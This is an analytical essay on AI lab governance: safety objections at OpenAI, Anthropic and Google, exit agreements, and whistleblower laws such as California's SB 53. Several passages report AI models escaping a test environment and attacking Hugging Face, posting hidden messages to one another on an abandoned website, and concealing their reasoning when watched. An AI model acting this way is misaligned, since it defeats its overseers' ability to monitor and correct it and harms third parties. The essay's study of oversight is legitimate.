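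An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they had not led to his departure. She also said that OpenAI had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined. If so, he was mistaken about when it happened or had a different incident in mind.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he raised a security concern and shared a document outside the company. They disagree about why he was fired, which outsiders can't judge without seeing the document and knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar ones. The warning he says he received for writing to the company's directors is more telling than the dismissal, because a rule against leaks gives no reason to punish someone for that. If his account is accurate, managers were discouraging staff from informing the people who were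 supposed to supervise management. OpenAI hasn't published the warning, so this claim rests on his word.

The board could have hired a specialist to test the company's defences and learned within weeks whether Aschenbrenner was right. It isn't publicly known whether the board did this, or which of his recommendations OpenAI adopted.

### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

OpenAI announced the superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Researchers need computing power to train and test models, so this was OpenAI's most concrete commitment to safety work up to then.

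Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power in recent months, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI closed the team and moved its members into other research groups, saying this would help the company reach its safety goals.

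Altman replied that he was very sad to see Leike leave and agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He did not address the promised computing power. That July, after US senators had asked about the promise, he described it as a commitment to devote at least 20% of OpenAI's computing power to safety work across the whole company.

OpenAI originally promised Leike's team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If it had secured 100 units by then, the promise was worth 20 units, or five a year. If the company had 500 units a year later, the team's five would be 1% of the total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while safety research received a shrinking share and the team felt short of computing power. Under Altman's later version, the 20% would grow with the company, but other teams' work would count towards it. OpenAI published no figures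 that would let outsiders check either version.

Leike had argued with the company's leaders for a long time, and they evidently knew what he wanted. He did not get it, and he does not say that anyone punished him for asking. Commercial pressure explains the refusal well, because every chip his team used could not serve customers or train the next product. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who taught Sutskever, blamed the leaders' motives. He said that people interested in safety had wanted to spend significant resources on it while "people interested in profits like Sam Altman didn't", as quoted in Fortune (2024). But Hinton did not work at OpenAI, and a leader who cared about safety might also have decided that the team was asking for too much.

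Sutskever's departure is harder to interpret. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and the other leaders. He later testified that he left because he had a big new vision that suited a new company, but also that the superalignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". Warm farewells from departing employees were weak evidence of what they thought, because of the agreements OpenAI was asking them to sign.

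### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement that barred him from ever criticising it. He refused, although he believed he would lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

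In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees who signed could not criticise the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Companies often pay departing staff extra for such a promise, but OpenAI employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned.

Altman responded within a day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the clause should not have been in any document and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" because he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that contained similar powers and carried his signature. This does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many long documents without reading them closely. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said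 that staff had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that he was to blame for not catching it sooner. Later in May the company removed the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his equity. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual.

Removing the clause was a small concession that delayed no product. Refusing to make it would have strongly supported the power explanation, but Altman did not refuse. However, OpenAI acted only after the press had exposed the terms, and Piper found that the company had earlier pressured departing employees who questioned them, giving some only days to sign. If Altman really didn't know, the failure was that no one had brought him a complaint that many departing employees must have had. The clause was also more valuable to OpenAI than the ease of removing it suggests. Public criticism from former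 researchers might put off investors and recruits, so commercial motives could explain why the company used it.

In June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, six of whom signed anonymously, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but that many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to dropping agreements that forbid criticism over risks, creating an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, letting staff discuss risks openly, and not punishing people who disclose confidential information after other channels have failed.

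The last request is the most contentious, because it would leave employees to judge when the other channels had failed. A company might reasonably fear that someone who had lost an argument would publish its security arrangements. The signatories accepted that trade secrets need protection, and wanted this request to apply only where no adequate anonymous process existed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. It did not publicly adopt the four commitments, some of which lawmakers later took up.

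### Altman before and after the crisis

The first prediction was that leaders act on a smaller share of safety objections as they gain control. November 2023 looks like a natural test because it allows a comparison of the same leader at the same company before and after a sudden event. Altman's formal power did not increase that month, and he did not rejoin the board until March 2024. But he became much harder to remove, because every later director knew what had happened to the directors who tried to remove him. He may not have felt more powerful, though, since a surprise dismissal might make a leader feel less secure for years.

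In the years before the crisis, OpenAI sometimes held products back. It released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse, and it spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before launching it in March 2023. It also promised computing power to its superalignment team. Over the same years, Amodei's group left in disagreement, and the company launched ChatGPT without telling the board.

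Afterwards OpenAI turned down requests for computing power and closed the superalignment team. By the end of 2024 it had also dissolved Campbell's team, which studied how ready the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. The Washington Post reported that testers had about a week to check the model GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. It continued to withhold some tools, including one for copying people's voices, and it delayed a voice feature for ChatGPT by a month, partly to make it better at refusing certain content.

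The later record looks somewhat worse, as the prediction implies, but this is weak evidence because the record includes only cases that became public, and small numbers vary a lot by chance. As an invented example, suppose Altman faced ten serious objections before the crisis and ten after it, and acted on five of the first ten and three of the second. If the crisis had changed nothing and eight of the twenty objections were going to succeed regardless, at least five of those eight would fall in the earlier period about 32% of the time.

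It is also hard to tell whether the crisis changed how Altman responded to safety objections, because so much else changed. ChatGPT had become the centre of a large business. Google released its Gemini models in December 2023, and Anthropic released a model in March 2024 that many users thought as good as OpenAI's best, so delaying a release now risked losing customers. OpenAI's staff more than doubled within a year of the crisis, and many of the new employees had joined a product company rather than a research laboratory. Campbell, who joined in 2021, testified that OpenAI shifted from research towards products during her years there, so some of the shift came before Altman's dismissal. The superalignment team had also lost its most senior advocate, because Sutskever left the board in November 2023 and largely stopped working at the company. The team's requests might have failed for that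 reason even if Altman had listened as he did before.

A better test would compare OpenAI with another lab over the same months. If Google DeepMind, which had nothing like the November crisis, also became less willing to delay products in 2024, competition would be a more likely cause than the crisis. That comparison would need records of internal objections at both companies, which neither has published.

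The exit agreements also bias the comparison. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI after losing an argument risked their savings if they talked about it. After that, most were free to speak. Outsiders would therefore have heard about more rejected objections from 2024 than from earlier years even if Altman had rejected the same share every year.

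## Legal and internal protection for objectors, 2024–2026

By the end of 2026, California and the European Union had laws protecting AI company staff who report dangers, and the US Congress was considering one. When a leader won't listen, a law can help in three ways: it can make the leader answer to someone else for the decision, give staff a way to take the objection to someone else, or stop the company from punishing the person who raised it. It can't make the leader weigh an argument fairly, and researchers have hardly tested whether powerful people take more advice when they have to account for their decisions.

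In June 2025, a group of experts advising California's governor recommended whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and more public information about AI companies (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). That September, the governor signed Senate Bill 53, which provides a little of all three.

### Who and what SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, have extra duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and OpenAI as the only large one. Google, Meta and Anthropic earned far more than $500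 million, so they were presumably left out because outsiders didn't know how much computation they had used to train their models.

An older California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager. SB 53 expanded what counts as a breach. A large developer now has to follow its own published safety framework, so an employee who sees it skip a test promised in the framework can report the breach. Developers also have to tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

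A smaller group, "covered employees", may also report dangers that break no law. These employees are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court may have to decide. The law does not cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. Legislators removed them from the bill late in the process, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises such late changes for narrowing who qualifies.

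The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must come from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
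- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

This would not cover a chatbot that contributed to 200 deaths one at a time, because no single incident would be large enough. It also would not cover a model that helped a criminal carry out an enormous cyberattack, because a human would be directing it.

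The law might not have protected even an employee who warned of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company's computers, which is conduct the law describes. But the employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 casualties. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the same incident in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* to argue that current law does not clearly protect such a warning.

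### The anonymous channel

Large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report anonymously inside the company, and must update the employee every month on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, but they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

The quarterly briefing for directors is probably the most useful part of SB 53 when a leader won't listen to objections, because a chief executive can no longer lawfully keep employees' safety reports from the board. But a lab can test and release a model between briefings. OpenAI's testers reportedly had about a week to check GPT-4o, so a report filed just after a briefing might not have reached the directors until months after the launch. And at a company like Meta, the leader can replace any director who reads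 a report and challenges the leader over it.

The quarterly reports should include both successful and failed objections, so directors could use them to check whether a chief executive rejects strong and weak objections alike. Companies don't have to publish the reports, so outsiders can't make the same check.

The reporting channel may not be fully anonymous. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if only a few people can use it, a company may be able to work out who filed a report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid it to try. Employees can file a report in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they also have "reasonable cause" for their belief. A researcher with a sincere hunch could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law if the company punished them.

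### If the employer retaliates

SB 53 puts the heavier burden of proof on the company in a retaliation case. The employee first has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report.

Suppose a court finds that an employee's report contributed to their dismissal, but thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed them anyway. The company would win under the usual civil standard, which requires more than 50%, but would probably lose under the stricter "clear and convincing" standard.

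This would help in a dispute like Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in which OpenAI said it fired him over a leak and he blamed his security memo. It wouldn't settle the dispute, because a company that fires everyone who shares a certain kind of document has good evidence of a reason unrelated to the safety objection.

A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. It must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees into silence. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

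An employee's lawsuit is a bigger risk to a company than the government's own penalty, which the Institute for Law & AI puts at up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. By comparison, a developer that breaks its safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

### Telling an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI thinks a new model could break into banks' computers on its own. The researcher hasn't seen anyone break the law, but wants to tell an outside organisation that tests AI models.

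The researcher would meet most of SB 53's conditions for protection. OpenAI is a frontier developer, and a safety researcher is almost certainly a covered employee. An autonomous attack on banks is on the list of dangers and could plausibly cost more than $1 billion. If test results support the worry, the researcher has reasonable cause.

When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects employees only if they report it to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect an OpenAI researcher who warns an outside evaluator instead. Even if the warning were accurate, OpenAI could enforce a confidentiality agreement against the researcher, and SB 53 would not stop the company from dismissing them for giving it.

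The researcher could go to the Attorney General instead, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. It may be better to first check whether OpenAI has skipped a test it promised in its safety framework. If it has, it has broken the law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

An outside evaluator's staff might discover that a lab had reported only its favourable results, but SB 53 doesn't protect them if the lab retaliates, because they don't work for the lab. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that the federal bill has the same gap. They propose covering anyone to whom a lab gives access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

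### The European Union and Congress

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. It was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions.

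The directive protects reports of breaches, so it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no rule. But the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing a dangerous model may itself be a breach. The larger limitation is geographic, since a researcher in San Francisco can use the tool but probably can't rely on European employment law after being dismissed in California.

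US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, go to a federal court if the department didn't act, and win reinstatement and double back pay.

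*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that back the bill, but Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records no progress on the bill since it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The defence bill was still going through Congress in early December, so these protections were not yet law.

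| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees, but only safety staff for dangers that break no law | Current and former staff, contractors, job applicants and some relatives | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of law and catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law and substantial, specific dangers |
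| Outside bodies they can tell about a danger | The state Attorney General or a federal authority | The AI Office or a national authority, if the danger is a breach | The US Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| Whether they can go public | Not explicitly protected | Protected in limited cases | Not protected |

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to strengthen the bill's remedies, because much of a senior researcher's pay may be in shares. Suppose a dismissed researcher earned $300,000 a year, had $2 million in unvested shares, and was out of work for six months. Double back pay would come to $300,000. Gitau and colleagues say courts haven't settled whether dismissed researchers can also recover the shares.

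They also object to the bill's wording on dangers, which requires the company to have failed to "appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the response was poor, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The requirement has the sensible purpose of giving the company a chance to fix a problem before an employee takes it to the government. But the employee often won't know what the company has done about a report, so a deadline for the company to reply would serve that purpose better.

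A separate House draft from Jay Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), combines whistleblower protection with outside audits. It would also override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). If the override covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, a federal right could replace the state one for staff in California, which would weaken their protection unless the federal right were at least as strong.

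### What the labs promise

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, to have published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 has since required large developers to have an anonymous channel, but not to publish their rules for using it.

OpenAI's anonymous internal hotline is open to employees and contractors, but SB 53 doesn't protect contractors who use it.

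Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. Complaints about that executive can go to the board, which also hears regularly about serious cases. The anonymous process covers breaches of the policy, so it doesn't obviously help someone who thinks the policy itself is too weak. Anthropic also promised not to use agreements that would stop former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

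Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and set out how staff can report misconduct. These codes weren't written for disputes about whether a model is safe, and a manager can reject a safety warning without committing misconduct.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would score 54%.

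Few of the companies had anyone independent of the leader to receive an objection. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, against 75% for Anthropic, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit. The study also assessed whether companies encourage staff to speak up, but a written framework is poor evidence of that, because only staff know how a company treats people who object.

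Vague wording in these frameworks matters more now that SB 53 lets staff report breaches of them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An employee can't easily report a company for failing to do something it only said it might consider. The law may make this worse by giving companies a reason to make fewer promises, since they risk a $1 million penalty for breaking one.

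### Outside reviews and self-censorship

Whistleblower laws rely on an employee to start the process, whereas an outside review makes a lab's leader answer to someone even if nobody complains. OpenAI has supported a federal measure that would require such reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Reviewers still depend on what staff tell them, and a whole team can keep quiet without being ordered to. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) expect some employees to censor themselves. These employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. They may also own shares that would lose value if a review delayed a launch.

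Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. They recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear instructions about what staff may disclose. The instructions would cost almost nothing, so a lab that refused to give them would struggle to blame competition.

A reviewer may also go easy on the company that pays it, as Enron's lawyers had reason to. Homewood and colleagues suggest choosing reviewers who sell the company no other services, but even those reviewers would want the company to hire them again.

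### Arguments against wider protection

A lab's training methods may be worth billions of dollars, and an employee who discloses them can't undo it. This is a strong argument against letting employees decide for themselves when to publish, but a weak one against letting them report to the government, because SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests and directs officials to strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

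Security is a better objection to protecting conversations with outside evaluators, because every extra person who knows how a lab protects its models is another target for spies. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year among thousands of companies, although victims may not have noticed or reported every incident. Labs can also vet reviewers, log which files they open and make them read sensitive documents on site.

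Those precautions work for an evaluator the lab has already approved, but not for an employee who emails a document to a stranger. A law could therefore protect reports to evaluators who already have access to the model, but not to everyone who claims to be an evaluator. That would protect the researcher in the example in many cases and add little risk for the lab.

Critics of wider protection can also point to the risk of weak complaints. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that SB 53's narrow coverage has an advantage, because people who work on safety will probably send better-informed reports. Wider coverage would bring more mistaken reports, and officials with little expertise in AI might struggle to sort them. Some employees who expect to be dismissed for poor work might file a complaint to protect themselves. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation whenever a company punishes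 someone within 90 days of a report, which would make such complaints more tempting, although the company could rebut the presumption.

Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have had protection for reporting "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and that courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. Requiring reasonable belief also excludes baseless complaints. It won't exclude every mistaken report, but a law that protected only correct ones would be useless, because nobody can be sure of being right before the model is released.

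### Whether anyone uses the channels

There is very little public evidence so far, and the labs don't appear to publish how many reports their internal channels receive. In July 2024, before any of these AI laws existed, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. So at least some employees were willing to go to the government when they could allege a legal violation.

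From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report on the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. The annual report will combine and anonymise them, so it probably won't show which labs' staff complained most. A low number of whistleblower reports would be hard to interpret, because staff might be getting results inside their companies or might doubt that the Attorney General can do anything. Protection against retaliation doesn't remove that doubt, which discouraged many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample.

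## Petitions, resignations and reversals, February–September 2026

By 2026 employees of the largest labs had new legal ways to report dangers, but most of the objections that became public that year came in resignation letters, social media posts and a petition. Several chief executives replied that they largely agreed. That response is surprising if power makes leaders dismiss criticism, unless agreeing required little of them.

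### Departures at the start of the year

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January. She had opposed a planned mode for adult conversations in ChatGPT and had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a colleague, which she denies. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story in February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

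Her objection could in principle help distinguish between the competing explanations. A company can test its child-safety filters, and postponing an adult mode would cost it some revenue without letting a rival build a more capable model first. But the press reports don't establish whether Altman heard her case or whether it changed the plans. OpenAI gave a specific reason for dismissing her, but outsiders can't see the personnel records needed to check it. SB 53 might not have helped her either, because a badly filtered chatbot harms people one at a time rather than in a single catastrophe.

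At about the same time, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and said that the team's research was wrapping up. This was a much milder ending than that of the superalignment team, whose leader resigned and complained that he couldn't get enough computing power.

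Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week in February. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and to keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig wrote in The New York Times that advertising would create "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI could have satisfied her only by giving up new income, so commercial motives explain its decision to run the ads well.

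Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, warned in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril" and said he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". AI was only one of several connected crises that worried him. Tech Brew's account doesn't mention Sharma asking Amodei to change any decision, so it gives no example of a refusal that power might explain.

Two of xAI's co-founders also left that week, by which point half of its founders had gone. Their farewells sounded friendly, though Musk implied that he had pushed them out. They may have had no safety concerns, or may have thought it unwise to criticise Musk in public.

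### What OpenAI's staff had seen before July

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The incident influenced most of the disputes that followed.

The incident may have surprised the public more than it surprised OpenAI's staff. In a letter to Altman on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while" (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Blumenthal adds that OpenAI's models had posted nearly 20,000 messages to one another on an abandoned German website. According to the researchers who found the messages, OpenAI seems to have known about the website by June and tried to cut off the models' access to it.

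The employee's remark is weak evidence because it comes from an unnamed person and was relayed by a magazine and a senator. If it is accurate, some staff knew about warning signs before July, but it doesn't show whether they reported them to Altman or what he did. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had told its board's safety committee about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The second answer would be especially useful because the committee has the power to stop a release. A list of its rejected recommendations would directly test whether OpenAI's leaders listen to a body that can overrule them.

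### An objection to Google's Pentagon contract

Also in July, Alex Turner published an essay on why he had left Google DeepMind. He had tried to stop Google from signing a deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the lab's head, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Turner later told New York City Council that Google signed while its senior policy staff were still reviewing those pages (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

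Turner's account answers more of the six questions than most. He gave a named leader a detailed objection before the decision, and the company went ahead without finishing its review. We have only Turner's version, and we don't know whether Hassabis read the pages or argued for them, or whether he could have stopped a contract that Google wanted.

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract and got their way. Turner's later objection failed, even though it included specific terms that Google could have written into its contract. As with Gebru, the number of people objecting seems to have mattered more than the quality of the objection, although military work may also have been worth more to Google by 2026.

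### A petition that executives signed

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that 1,171 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories expect AI systems to take over much of AI research soon, and fear that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They argue that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

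Many senior people signed, including Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement", according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). On the day the statement appeared, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

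Meta declined to comment, although Zhao, its chief scientist, had written that society might not be ready for the current rate of progress. He could sign as an individual, but only Mark Zuckerberg, who holds about 60% of the votes, could be sure of committing the company. Google did not reply in time for the report. The two companies that endorsed the statement at once were the two without a majority shareholder, as we would expect if concentrated control makes leaders less receptive. But declining to comment is not necessarily a refusal. Hassabis had also recently proposed an international body to set standards for new models, and Musk, who has more formal power than any other lab leader, backed the idea.

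Amodei was one of the signatories, and Anthropic had already called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). The endorsements therefore don't show that staff persuaded their leaders. A leader who already agrees with the staff has no chance to show receptivity, and the weight-of-advice formula is undefined in that case because it divides zero by zero.

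The statement is also not a safety objection in the usual sense, because the signatories did not call any particular decision, product or practice at their own companies unsafe. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another lab, came closer to one by adding that he would like labs to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### OpenAI's preparedness team

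OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) includes both accounts. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

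The two sides mostly disagree about what to call the change. Both say that senior staff in separate teams each handle one kind of risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job over it. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. But OpenAI had already moved its safety work back into its research division in July, when the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Achiam had also left by August. The Financial Times reported that repeated reorganisations had frustrated staff.

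The Next Web notes that splitting up such a team has the advantage of putting the people who assess a risk beside the engineers who can fix it. Tost and colleagues' experiment on cooperation also suggests that managers may listen more to a safety researcher on their own team than to one whose job is to block them.

But a researcher inside a product team may end up judging colleagues' work, or their own, as Enron's lawyers did. A middle manager who wants to ship the product may not pass on the researcher's objections. Jain can still combine the separate assessments, so warnings may still reach the top. We would need to know how many reached Altman before and after the change to judge its effect.

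In early August, within days of the reorganisation, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company's rules call a critical threshold. This delayed OpenAI in a race with Anthropic and Google, so it is some evidence that its leaders don't always put speed first. OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision or whether anyone had objected. It may also have had little choice, since ignoring the threshold might have violated SB 53.

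### Astra's release and the chief scientist's warning

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than before and sometimes seemed to conceal its reasoning when it knew someone was watching. Blumenthal's letter also reports safety researchers' warnings that changes to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, could make it harder to investigate incidents like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had relied on some of these researchers to investigate that attack.

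Here experts objected to something OpenAI itself was doing, a few weeks after an incident that showed why monitoring matters. OpenAI released the model anyway. That looks like the kind of refusal that Tost and colleagues' work would predict, but it doesn't show that power was the cause. The changes may have made the model more capable, in which case competition would also explain the decision. It is also unclear whether the researchers warned early enough to affect the release. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem.

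Three days later Pachocki called for caution in a blog post. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. But on 28 August OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

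As OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki might sincerely want everyone to slow down while helping to run a company that hasn't. He also argued that researchers will need more powerful AI to make later systems safe, which gives even someone worried about the pace a reason to keep training. His post shows that concern about speed had reached the top of OpenAI, but not that it had changed the company's plans.

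### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff recognised the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

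Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only a few months, on making models more capable rather than safer. But he had less financial reason than most to exaggerate or to stay quiet, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Employees who knew more about safety also backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan clearly on track to control superintelligent systems. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

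More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026) warns in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that an idea can spread simply because people keep repeating it, so the size of the audience doesn't make Coxon more likely to be right. But it did make him much harder to ignore, because while a chief executive can leave a memo unanswered, silence about a post that has alarmed senators may harm the company more than a reply would.

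Anthropic at first defended itself in general terms. A spokesperson said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson cited the company's tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also wanted a "lawful, verifiable" way for the whole industry to control the pace of releases.

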